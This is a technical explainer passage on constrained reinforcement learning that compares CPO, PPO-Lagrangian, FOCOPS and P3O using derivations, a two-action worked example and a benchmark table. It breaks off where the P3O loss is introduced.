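# First-order and clipped-objective methods for constrained policy optimization

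## The constrained problem and the second-order update these methods replace

Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the constrained version, actions can also incur a cost, and the agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a fixed limit. A walking robot might earn reward for speed and incur cost for every moment it spends outside a safe area. A language model might earn reward for helpful answers and incur cost for harmful ones. The standard method for neural networks, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), dates from 2017. It is a second-order method because it uses both gradients and the curvature of a distance between policies. This curvature is a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the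 network. Since 2020, researchers have proposed first-order methods that use only ordinary gradient steps.

A simpler approach is to subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed rate and maximize the difference. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot tell before training which rate will yield the required safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred massive costs at a penalty rate of 1, while at a rate of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Setting a limit on cost instead makes the safety requirement part of the problem and leaves the algorithm to find the rate.

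### Policies, returns and the cost limit

At each step the agent observes a state s, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, and picks an action a. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network with parameters θ computes these probabilities. The environment then returns a reward R and a cost C and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of later steps, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The reward return and the cost return of a policy are

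J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R_t ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C_t ],

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem of this kind together with a cost limit d. Its solution is the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d, which are the feasible policies. A CMDP may have several costs, each with a limit of its own, but one is enough to show how the algorithms work.

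When there are few states and actions and the environment's dynamics are known, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. This doesn't work for a robot with dozens of continuous joint readings, so we have to search over the parameters of a neural network instead.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy with J_C exactly at d can have some episodes far above d, provided others fall below it. Ray and colleagues call the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning, but note that one could instead limit the probability of a large total cost, the average over the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately. CPO constrains the expected cost J_C.

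Most of what follows uses the advantage A_R(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected return from s when π chooses the first action too. It measures how much better a is than the policy's average in that state. A_C(s, a) is the same difference for cost. Both average to zero in every state when actions are drawn from π.

### A problem with two actions

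A very small CMDP shows these parts at work. It has one state and lasts one step, so γ = 0. The action "slow" brings reward 1 and cost 0, the action "fast" brings reward 3 and cost 1, and the limit is d = 0.25. If p is the probability of "fast", then

J_R = 1 + 2p  and  J_C = p.

Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy uses the largest p the limit allows, 0.25, and earns an expected reward of 1.5. This policy mixes the two actions at random. An agent that always had to take the same action would have to choose "slow" and would earn a reward of only 1.

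The multiplier ν (nu) is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. At this optimum ν = 2, because loosening the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best reward from 1.50 to 1.52. "Fast" is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as "slow". If ν is 1.9, the agent does best to go fast always, at four times the permitted cost, and if ν is 2.1, it does best never to go fast. This is a small version of the four-legged robot's problem. Even when ν is exactly 2, every value of p earns the same net reward, so something besides the multiplier has to hold the policy at the limit, p = 0.25.

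### Why old data give only an estimate

Training proceeds in rounds. The agent runs its current policy π, records what happens, and computes a new policy π′ from the record. To choose π′ well, the algorithm needs to know J_R(π′) and J_C(π′) before anyone has run π′. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma, gives both:

J_R(π′) − J_R(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_R(s, a) ],

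where s comes from ρ_π′, a comes from π′, and A_R is the advantage under the old policy π. The state distribution ρ_π′ records how much of its discounted time the new policy spends in each state. The same equation holds for cost, with C in place of R.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives the short proof in an appendix. On average, an advantage equals the immediate reward, plus γ times the old policy's expected return from the next state, minus its expected return from the present state. Summing the advantages along a trajectory of π′, with weight γ^t at step t, cancels each next-state term against the present-state term of the following step. This leaves the trajectory's discounted rewards minus the old policy's expected return from the starting state, which on average equals J_R(π′) − J_R(π).

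The trouble lies in ρ_π′. The recorded states come from the old policy, and the lemma needs states from the new one. If the old policy never took the robot through a certain doorway, its records contain nothing about the room beyond. Running every candidate policy to find out would be slow, and in a safety problem it would defeat the purpose. Trust-region methods therefore keep the old states and correct only the actions, by weighting each recorded action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

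L_R(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ (π′(a|s) / π(a|s)) · A_R(s, a) ],

where s now comes from ρ_π and a from π. L_R is a surrogate for the change in reward return, and L_C, with A_C in place of A_R, is the surrogate for the change in cost return. Both are exact at π′ = π and have the correct gradient there. Farther away they drift. Schulman and colleagues explain why in terms of disagreements between the two policies: the surrogate accounts for the first time π′ acts differently from π, but not for what further differences do in the states this leads to. If the policies disagree with probability at most α in any state, the error is therefore of order α². As Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out, an improvement in the surrogate is consequently no guarantee of an improvement in the true return.

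The two-action example leaves all of this out because it has only one state, so ρ_π and ρ_π′ are the same and the surrogates are exact however far p moves. A method that handles the example perfectly can still give a wrong estimate of a new policy's cost on a robot.

### One update of CPO

CPO replaces both returns with their surrogates and keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the surrogates to mean something. At round k it looks for the policy π that solves

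maximize L_R(π)  subject to  J_C(π_k) + L_C(π) ≤ d  and  average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they coincide. The policies within distance δ of the current one make up the trust region; Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. They prove that an exact solution of this problem satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

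where ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, over all states. The second term is the allowance for the shift in states. It vanishes at γ = 0, though at the discount factors common in robotics it is large. The same paper also derives an update with no such allowance, which subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward and adds one to the cost, but its steps are too small to be of practical use.

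An exact solution is infeasible for a neural network policy, so each update relies on several approximations. The agent first collects a batch of steps (50,000 to 100,000 in the paper's experiments), then estimates advantages using one value network for reward and another for cost. These estimates contain sampling error, which affects the rest of the update.

Next the algorithm simplifies the three functions around the current parameters θ_k. It replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight lines, whose slopes are the gradients g and b. The KL divergence needs a quadratic, because at the current policy both its value and its gradient are zero. With Δθ for the change in parameters and c = J_C(π_k) − d for the present excess of cost over the limit, the problem becomes

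maximize gᵀΔθ  subject to  c + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0  and  ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

H is the Fisher information matrix, the local curvature of the KL divergence. It measures how much a change in parameters changes the policy's behaviour. This varies by weight, since some weights barely affect the network's actions and others affect them a great deal. Backpropagation computes the gradients efficiently. Approximating the surrogates as linear introduces a second error, since neither is exactly linear.

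The simplified problem has a neat solution. For two numbers λ and ν,

Δθ = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb).

The step is in the direction of the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient, with both gradients rescaled by H⁻¹. With a single cost constraint, λ and ν have closed-form solutions. CPO recomputes ν from scratch at each update.

H⁻¹ makes the update computationally demanding. Schulman and colleagues' simulated walker had a policy with 8,206 parameters, for which H has about 67 million entries; for a model with a billion parameters, it would have 10^18. CPO therefore never forms the matrix. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves an equation such as Hx = g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten multiplications were enough and estimated that a naive program would spend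 more than 90 percent of its computation on them. CPO has to solve for H⁻¹b as well as H⁻¹g, which doubles the work. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds introduces a third error.

Papers on first-order methods tend to cite this computation as a drawback, and they overstate it for small networks. In the same appendix, Schulman and colleagues observe that estimating H from a tenth of the data does little harm to the step, and the multiplications then take about as much computation as the gradient itself. The objection about error is stronger. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, identify three sources of error in CPO (sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and conjugate gradient) and design their own method to remove the last two. Sampling error and the shift in states remain in any method that learns from experience.

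Because of these errors, the proposed step may violate the constraints it was computed to satisfy. CPO checks the step with a backtracking line search, which evaluates the surrogates and the KL divergence at the proposed parameters and shortens the step until the constraints hold on the recorded data. Each trial requires another pass of the data through the network. Schulman and colleagues report that without a line search, their unconstrained method, TRPO, occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. The search tests the surrogate cost, not the true cost, which can be measured only by running the new policy.

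Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearized cost constraint. CPO then makes a recovery step,

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b,

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest and disregards reward. A batch that goes into recovery brings no progress on the task, and Zhang and colleagues count this waste of samples against the method.

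If p is the only parameter in the two-action example, then g = 2, b = 1 and H = 1/(p(1 − p)), and with δ = 0.01 the longest permitted step is √(0.02 · p(1 − p)). Starting from p = 0.1, the trust region limits the first three updates, which end at about 0.142, 0.192 and 0.248, with ν = 0 each time because the cost limit does not yet constrain the step. In the fourth update, the cost limit stops the step at exactly 0.25, and the formulas give ν = 2. Starting from p = 0.6, the longest step is 0.069, which is too short to reach 0.25, so CPO makes a recovery step to 0.531 and needs several more before it can optimize reward again.

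### Clipping in place of a trust region

First-order methods need some other way to keep the new policy near the old one, and most of them borrow it from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm without constraints. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the same surrogate and write r for the probability ratio π′(a|s) / π(a|s), which equals 1 before the update. The PPO objective is

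E[ min( r · A_R, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_R ) ],

where clip cuts r off at the two ends of the range and ε is typically 0.2. For an action better than average, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, and then the term goes flat. For an action worse than average, lowering its probability helps until r reaches 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If a good action has become less likely by mistake, say with r = 0.7, the term stays active and its gradient pushes the probability back up.

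To first order around the old policy, the clipped objective equals the plain surrogate. Clipping lets the program make several passes over one batch with an ordinary optimizer, without the matrix H or a line search. Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the surrogate with no safeguard averaged −0.39.

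Clipping only approximates a trust region, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability further but does not limit how far the whole policy can move. In the two-action example, the expected reward at p = 0.1 is 1.2, so "fast" has an advantage of 1.8 and "slow" one of −0.2. The gradient of the term for "fast" becomes zero at p = 0.12. The term for "slow" keeps pushing p upward until the probability of "slow" has dropped from 0.9 to 0.72, at p = 0.28. With enough passes over the batch, one PPO update can therefore raise p to 0.28, where the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.13, or thirteen times CPO's δ. Implementations often add a stopping rule for this reason. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), for instance, ends the passes as soon as the measured divergence exceeds a threshold.

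The cost surrogate can have a clipped form too. Belouadah and colleagues use

E[ max( r · A_C, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_C ) ],

with a maximum where the reward version has a minimum. In both cases the formula takes the less favourable of two estimates, which is the lower one for reward and the higher one for cost.

### Multipliers and PPO-Lagrangian

PPO has no notion of a limit, and the oldest way to give it one is to learn the price on cost during training. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into

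max over π, min over ν ≥ 0, of  J_R(π) − ν · (J_C(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a growing ν makes the objective as bad as one likes, so the best policy in this combined problem has to be feasible. A primal-dual method works on both sides at once. It improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price by the rule

ν ← max(0, ν + α · (J_C(π) − d)),

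where α is a learning rate. The price goes up while the policy overspends and comes down, never below zero, while it underspends.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the policy step of this scheme. In each round, the agent collects a batch with its current policy, and the program uses the batch to estimate J_C, A_R and A_C. It then updates ν and runs PPO on the combined advantage A_R − νA_C, which is positive only if an action's extra reward exceeds ν times its extra cost. In the two-action example at p = 0.1, the combined advantage of "fast" is 0.9 · (2 − ν), so PPO raises p when ν is below 2 and lowers it when ν is above 2.

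PPO-Lagrangian's simplicity has drawbacks. CPO solves for the ν that meets the linearized limit at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian keeps a running estimate, and Achiam and colleagues stress that only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. If ν starts at zero in the example, p has to pass 0.25 before ν begins to rise, a delay that some later methods try to shorten. If the learning rate for ν is too small, ν never rises fast enough to curb violations, and if it is too large, the agent overreacts to each violation and becomes too cautious. Starting with a high ν does not solve the problem either. When Achiam and colleagues started a primal-dual method with trust-region steps at ν = 1,000 in their simplest environments, the agent stayed within its limit but could lose a good deal of reward.

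Those experiments favoured CPO. In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated navigation tasks with randomly placed hazards. To their surprise, CPO kept to the limit much less well than PPO-Lagrangian, although PPO-Lagrangian also earned much less reward. CPO's theoretical guarantee had not held for its approximate updates, which weakened the case for the extra computation that second-order information requires.

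Later first-order methods avoid the Fisher matrix in three ways. Some solve CPO's problem in policy space, treating the action probabilities themselves as the unknowns, and then fit the network to the solution by gradient descent, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020. Others replace the constraint with a penalty on any cost above d, weighted heavily enough that exceeding d does not improve the penalized objective. A third group switches between two objectives and needs no penalty weight. These methods use the reward gradient to raise reward while the estimated cost is within the limit, and the cost gradient to lower cost while it is not. In the two-action example, a switching method raises p whenever it is below 0.25 and lowers it whenever it is above.

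## FOCOPS: solving for the best policy first, then fitting the network to it

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS; Zhang et al., 2020) starts from the same constrained problem as CPO. It first ignores the network and solves for the best action probabilities, which have a nearly closed-form solution. It then trains the network by ordinary gradient descent to match that solution, so it doesn't use the Fisher matrix H.

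The same three researchers had already used this scheme in *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018) on problems with a reward and no cost limit, and several parts of FOCOPS come from that paper. The scheme is still used, for example in *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026), which derives a target policy in the same way and then fits a generative model to it.

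### The best policy when any policy is allowed

At round k, FOCOPS poses the same update problem as CPO, which is to find the policy π with the highest reward surrogate among those whose surrogate cost stays within d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy π_k stays within δ. The only difference is that π can be any policy, including ones the network cannot represent.

The problem is convex when we optimize the probabilities π(a|s) directly, so any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, and every local optimum is global. Both surrogates are weighted sums of these probabilities, which makes the objective and the cost constraint linear, and the KL divergence is a convex function of π. This convexity doesn't carry over to network weights, because the probabilities depend on them nonlinearly. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections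 leaves the policy unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks generally gives a different policy, which may have a lower return and a higher cost. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build on the same contrast and call the problem over network parameters generally intractable.

Because the problem is convex, we can replace the two constraints with penalty terms weighted by Lagrange multipliers without changing the answer, provided some policy meets the cost limit and lies strictly inside the trust region (Slater's condition). To guarantee that such a policy exists, Zhang and colleagues assume that the current policy π_k is feasible. If J_C(π_k) ≤ d, then π_k itself satisfies the condition, since its divergence from itself is zero. If π_k is over the limit, the trust region may contain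 no feasible policy, as in the two-action example at p = 0.6, where CPO had to take a recovery step. The assumption is stronger than necessary, and Liu and colleagues require only that a feasible policy exist somewhere inside the trust region.

With a price λ on distance from the old policy and a price ν on cost, the Lagrangian is

λδ + ν(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) + E_s[ Σ_a π(a|s) · (A_R − νA_C) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_k)[s] ],

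where E_s is the average over the old policy's states and KL(π ‖ π_k)[s] is the divergence in state s. The surrogates appear here without their common factor 1/(1 − γ), which is why the cost limit carries a factor 1 − γ. For fixed prices, the best choice in one state does not depend on the choice in any other, so we can treat each state separately and maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) · [ A_R − νA_C − λ log( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ) ]

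over probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that A_R − νA_C − λ log(π/π_k) has the same value for every action in the state. Solving for π gives

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( (A_R − νA_C) / λ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s), the sum of the numerators over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The new policy is the old one reweighted. Actions whose extra reward outweighs ν times their extra cost gain probability at the expense of the rest. The price λ sets how sharply: close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the best action in each state, while a very large λ leaves the old policy as it was. To find the right prices, we substitute π* back into the Lagrangian and minimize

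λδ + ν(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) + λ · E_s[ log Z(s) ]

over λ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0. This is the dual problem, and it has only two unknowns however large the network is.

In the two-action example, suppose the current policy goes fast with probability p = 0.2. The odds of "fast" are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and its combined advantage exceeds that of "slow" by 2 − ν, so the new odds are 0.25 · exp((2 − ν)/λ). With λ = 1 and no penalty on cost (ν = 0), the new odds are 1.85 and p is about 0.65, far over the limit. Reaching exactly p = 0.25 requires odds of 1/3, so exp(2 − ν) must equal 4/3, which gives ν of about 1.71. This is less than the multiplier of 2 at the optimum because the penalty on distance from the current policy also limits the increase in p. Once p is at 0.25, keeping it there requires ν = 2.

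### Fitting the network

For a robot, nobody can write out π* for every state and action, and the network can usually only approximate it. FOCOPS therefore minimizes the average of KL(π_θ ‖ π*)[s] over the recorded states, where π_θ is the network's policy. Substituting the formula for π* splits this divergence into three terms:

KL(π_θ ‖ π*)[s] = KL(π_θ ‖ π_k)[s] + log Z(s) − (1/λ) · E[ A_R − νA_C ],

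with the expectation over actions from π_θ. Z(s) is the hard part to compute, since it requires a sum or an integral over every possible action. But it does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient. The remaining expectation is over actions from the new policy, and the batch contains actions from the old one, so the usual ratio r = π_θ(a|s) / π_k(a|s) corrects for the difference. The gradient is

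∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_k)[s] − (1/λ) · E[ ∇r · (A_R − νA_C) ],

with a now drawn from π_k. The program can estimate all of this from its recorded data.

At the start of the fit the first term is zero, so FOCOPS moves the weights in the same direction as PPO-Lagrangian would at the same ν. As the policy moves away from π_k, the first term pulls it back. Multiplied by −λ, the loss is the reward surrogate minus ν times the cost surrogate minus λ times the KL divergence, up to constants. This is PPO-Lagrangian with a KL penalty in place of clipping, and one could have written it down without the two-step argument. In Schulman and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty performed worse than clipping. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier method has a similar resemblance and say that, as far as they know, it was the first with a gradient of this form to outperform clipped PPO. The two-step derivation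 shows that if λ and ν are set correctly and the network is flexible enough, the loss is minimized by the best feasible policy within the trust region.

### How the program sets the two prices

Finding the dual variables λ and ν is harder. The dual problem still contains Z(s), and its solution changes every round. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to solve for large state and action spaces, so they fix λ throughout training at a value found by trial and adjust ν by one gradient step per round.

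The gradient step needs the derivative of the dual function with respect to ν, which is

(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) − E[ A_C(s, a) ],

with s from the old policy's state distribution and a from π*. Corollary 2 of the paper prints the reward advantage in place of A_C. This is a misprint, since the proof in the appendix ends with the cost advantage. A quick check also shows which one is right. At the best ν above zero the derivative vanishes, and with A_C this means that the surrogate cost of π* equals d, as it should. The printed version would instead tie the gain in reward to the room left under the cost limit. In the two-action example with λ = 1, it would settle at p = 0.225 and leave part of the allowance unused. The misprint has spread to the tutorial for OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, where the OmniSafe tutorial gives the same formula.

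It does no harm in practice because the program discards the term. Zhang and colleagues argue that the term can be set to zero because π* is close to π_k, under which every advantage averages to zero. With the factor 1 − γ absorbed into the step size, the remaining update rule for ν is the same as PPO-Lagrangian's, except that FOCOPS caps ν at ν_max.

The discarded term is small, but near the limit the remaining term is also small, so dropping one can reverse the direction of the update. At p = 0.2 with ν = 0 and λ = 1, the full derivative is 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.40, and descending the dual function raises ν before the policy moves. The shortened derivative is 0.05, so the program leaves ν at zero and p rises past 0.25, with the same delay as in PPO-Lagrangian. The program's multiplier therefore reacts to the cost of the last update instead of anticipating the cost of the next one, as it does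 in the derivation.

CVPO, a method by Liu and colleagues, solves the dual problem for both Lagrange multipliers at every iteration. In continuous action spaces, it samples a number of actions in each state and treats them as the full set. It can do this because it trains networks that estimate the long-run reward and cost of any action in any state, whereas FOCOPS has advantage estimates only for the actions the agent took. These networks can also learn from old data, and Liu and colleagues report needing up to 1,000 times fewer samples than methods that use only fresh data. However, CVPO is a more complicated algorithm.

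### Keeping the fit inside the trust region

If λ is fixed, the loss does not guarantee that the new policy stays within δ of the old one, so FOCOPS adds two safeguards. A recorded state contributes to the gradient only while KL(π_θ ‖ π_k)[s] is at most δ. FOCOPS also stops the whole fit as soon as the average divergence over the batch exceeds δ.

The filter comes from the 2018 method. Vuong and colleagues limited the divergence in every state as well as on average, and proved that the best policy then uses a larger λ in any state that would otherwise exceed its limit. In their implementation, they replaced these separate values of λ with a filter. FOCOPS keeps the filter although its own problem limits only the average divergence. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a first-order method is accurate only near its starting point. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper,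 was not sure this made sense, since a policy that has drifted far from π_k in some state may also be far from π* there and need more correction. The filter removes both terms of the gradient, including the one that would pull the policy back.

Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that δ serves much of the purpose of λ, and the two-action example supports this. With λ = 1, ν = 0 and δ = 0.02, the value Zhang and colleagues used for most tasks, the fit moves from p = 0.2 toward 0.65 but stops soon after 0.28, where the divergence reaches 0.02. Without the filter, a λ of about 4.4 would have stopped the fit at the same point. With the filter, the fit also stops there for any smaller λ, so the choice of λ hardly matters as long as the safeguards cut the fit short.

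In each round, the agent collects a batch with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates J_C and both advantages, then updates ν once. It then goes through the batch in small portions, up to ten times, adjusting the value networks and the policy network on each portion. It stops early if the policy diverges too far from the one that collected the batch. The algorithm uses no line search or separate recovery step. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, ν keeps rising from round to round until the updates favor lower cost.

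OmniSafe's code differs from this in two places. It adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy, and it divides the combined advantage by 1 + ν. The division has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1 + ν, so it keeps the target policy closer to the current one, more strongly as ν grows. In the example at λ = 1, reaching p = 0.25 would take a ν of about 1.33 instead of 1.71. Belouadah and colleagues ran their 2026 comparison in OmniSafe, so their FOCOPS scores are for this variant.

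### What the guarantee covers

Since π* solves CPO's problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues' bound applies to it, with the same allowance above d for the shift in states. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an approximate upper bound on the worst violation throughout training, but it is weak at their settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the allowance is 1,980 times the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. If that advantage is only 0.05, the bound permits 99 units of cost above the limit.

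The bound applies to π*, but the agent runs the fitted network, and the bound does not account for the error of the fit. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this point and asked whether FOCOPS might be less safe than CPO in some environments. FOCOPS also does not fit the network to π* itself, because the bound requires the λ and ν that solve the dual problem, and FOCOPS uses a fixed λ and a lagging ν. CPO's practical update falls short of its theory too, but it checks the surrogate cost of each step before taking it, while FOCOPS checks only the divergence. FOCOPS avoids the approximation errors that Zhang and colleagues criticize in CPO, but it introduces its own through inexact values of λ and ν and the unfinished fit.

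The simplifications do less damage to the point where training settles. Suppose the policy and ν have both stopped changing, with ν strictly between 0 and its cap. Then J_C equals d, because otherwise ν would still move. The KL term has zero gradient at the current policy, so the gradient of J_R − νJ_C must also be zero. These are the standard first-order conditions for a solution of the original constrained problem, and they hold for any λ. In the two-action example, the resting point is p = 0.25 and ν = 2. Belouadah and colleagues object that projection methods such as FOCOPS do not preserve the solution of the original problem. That is a fair objection to a single update, but it does not apply to this resting point. Training may still swing around the resting point without reaching it, and the lag in ν makes this more likely.

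Their objection also applies to CUP (*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, 2022), another projection method. CUP first improves the policy without regard to cost and then looks for the nearest policy that meets the cost limit.

### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on two sets of simulated robot tasks. In the first six tasks, a robot earned reward for moving and incurred cost equal to its speed. The cost limit was half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps. The other two tasks repeated Achiam and colleagues' circle task with a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The comparison included CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a learned multiplier with TRPO's second-order step. The table gives the average reward over ten random seeds, with the cost in brackets.

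| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.1) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah (152.0) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper (82.8) | 1,434 (81.3) | 750 (87.6) | 1,167 (80.4) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid (20.1) | 471 (18.9) | 4,062 (19.2) | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,530 (18.6) |
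| Swimmer (24.5) | 29.7 (24.7) | 21.2 (28.6) | 20.3 (23.9) | 31.9 (25.3) |
| Walker2d (81.9) | 2,074 (81.7) | 1,153 (80.8) | 1,040 (78.1) | 2,486 (81.3) |
| Ant, circle (50) | 637 (50.4) | 417 (50.4) | 391 (50.0) | 966 (49.9) |
| Humanoid, circle (50) | 1,025 (50.3) | 698 (49.6) | 671 (47.9) | 1,106 (49.9) |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on seven of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by almost 9 percent. FOCOPS also ended slightly over the limit on HalfCheetah, and about 3 percent over on Swimmer. The derivation assumes that the initial policy is feasible. On Swimmer and the Ant circle task it was not, but the rising multiplier still brought the cost down. In a further test on the speed-limit tasks, FOCOPS also learned to keep to limits of 25 and 75 percent of the unconstrained agent's cost.

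The comparison with CPO suggests that second-order information did not justify its extra computation on these tasks. However, FOCOPS used a trust region of 0.02 on the speed-limit tasks and CPO used 0.01, so some of the gap may come from FOCOPS taking longer steps.

FOCOPS's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is less certain. In the main results, FOCOPS earned almost ten times as much reward on Humanoid. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues report rewards as a share of what unconstrained PPO earned. By that measure, FOCOPS reached 0.87 on Humanoid and PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.73, with the same cap on its multiplier as in the main experiments. The averages over the six speed-limit tasks were 0.73 for FOCOPS and 0.66 for PPO-Lagrangian. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main table and suggest a modest advantage. In Belouadah and colleagues' later Humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian earned more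 than FOCOPS.

Zhang and colleagues also took the best run of each algorithm that ended within the cost limit and tested it on ten new random seeds. FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks, but its average cost was above the limit on three. The excess was within the margin of error on Ant and HalfCheetah but not on Humanoid, where the cost averaged 21.6 against a limit of 20.1. Results in newer environments are also mixed. *CRAX* (2026), a suite of simulated safety tasks, ranks FOCOPS and P3O as the strongest methods it tested, but in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), FOCOPS averaged a cost of 45.1 against a limit of 25 on the second of three levels of a driving task.

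The last experiments vary the two settings that the theory would compute but the program leaves to the user. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 0.1 and 5. The best was 1.5, and the others earned 7.4 percent less reward on average. They call the method largely insensitive to λ, which is true between about 1 and 3, but at 0.1 the loss was 27 percent. Cost stayed close to the limit throughout, so a poor λ reduced reward but did not make the agent unsafe.

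Removing the cap on ν reduced reward by only 0.3 percent compared with the best cap, 2. Lowering the cap to 1 left reward about the same, but HalfCheetah and Swimmer exceeded their limits by more than 20 percent because ν could no longer rise high enough to enforce them. The same happens in the two-action example. With ν capped at 1, going fast is always the better choice, even after the penalty, so p climbs toward 1.

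## P3O: replacing the constraint with a penalty of finite size

PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS have to find the right cost multiplier while the policy is changing, and their multipliers adjust late. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, which uses a penalty coefficient κ that can stay fixed. (Linrui Zhang, the lead author, is not the Yiming Zhang who led the FOCOPS paper.) P3O subtracts κ from the objective for each unit of expected cost above the limit d and nothing for cost below it. κ has to be large enough that the penalty outweighs any reward gained by exceeding the limit, but it does not have to match the multiplier ν. RePO and CS-RLHF later applied penalties of this form to language models, and other researchers have trained physical robots with P3O.

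### Why the hinge can be exact

The hinge penalty turns the constrained problem into

maximize J_R(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d).

In the two-action example, the objective is 1 + 2p − κ · max(0, p − 0.25). Its slope is 2 below p = 0.25 and 2 − κ above. For any κ greater than 2, whether 2.5 or 100, the objective rises until p = 0.25 and then falls, so its maximum is exactly the constrained optimum. A fixed linear penalty on all cost misses this optimum: the maximum is at p = 1, which violates the constraint, if the coefficient is below 2, and at p = 0 if it is above 2.

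A penalty is exact if it has the same solutions as the constraint at a finite factor. The hinge can be exact because it has a corner at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to κ and can cancel any reward slope smaller than κ. A squared penalty, κ · max(0, J_C − d)², has no corner. Its slope is zero at the limit and grows with the excess, so a policy at the limit can always gain more reward by going slightly over than the penalty subtracts. In the example, the best p under a squared penalty is 0.25 + 1/κ, which is 0.30 at κ = 20 and 0.26 at κ = 100, and approaches 0.25 only as κ goes to infinity. Belouadah and colleagues give this as the general rule for smooth penalties, and add that even penalties with a corner need further regularity conditions to be exact at a finite factor.

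A logarithmic barrier errs in the other direction. Interior-point Policy Optimization (2020), which Zhang, Shen and colleagues consider the closest method to their own, adds a term such as (1/t) · log(d − J_C), which falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below. The best p in the example is then 0.25 − 1/(2t), or 0.225 at t = 20. The barrier is also undefined above the limit, so the policy must start feasible.

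### The loss

P3O starts from the constrained update, moves the constraint into the objective with a hinge, and clips both surrogates in place of a trust region. The program minimizes

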